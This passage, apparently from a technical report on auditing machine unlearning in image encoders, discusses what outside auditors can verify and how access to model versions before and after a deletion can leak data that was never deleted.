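| Outside auditor | That a new or updated head can recognise a deleted class | That the ability comes from the deleted data, or that a class the audit misses is gone |

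A data owner or auditor could learn much more with the model owner's help. If the model owner shared the retain set and training code, an auditor could train reference encoders and run the model owner's tests independently. This would be practical for small encoders, but it would give the auditor everyone else's training data.

The attack that compared ridge heads from before and after a deletion showed that giving people access to both versions of a model is itself risky. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that such access also exposes data that nobody asked to delete. A company can reduce this risk by giving each data owner the old and new embeddings of only their own images, but it must then verify whose images they are.
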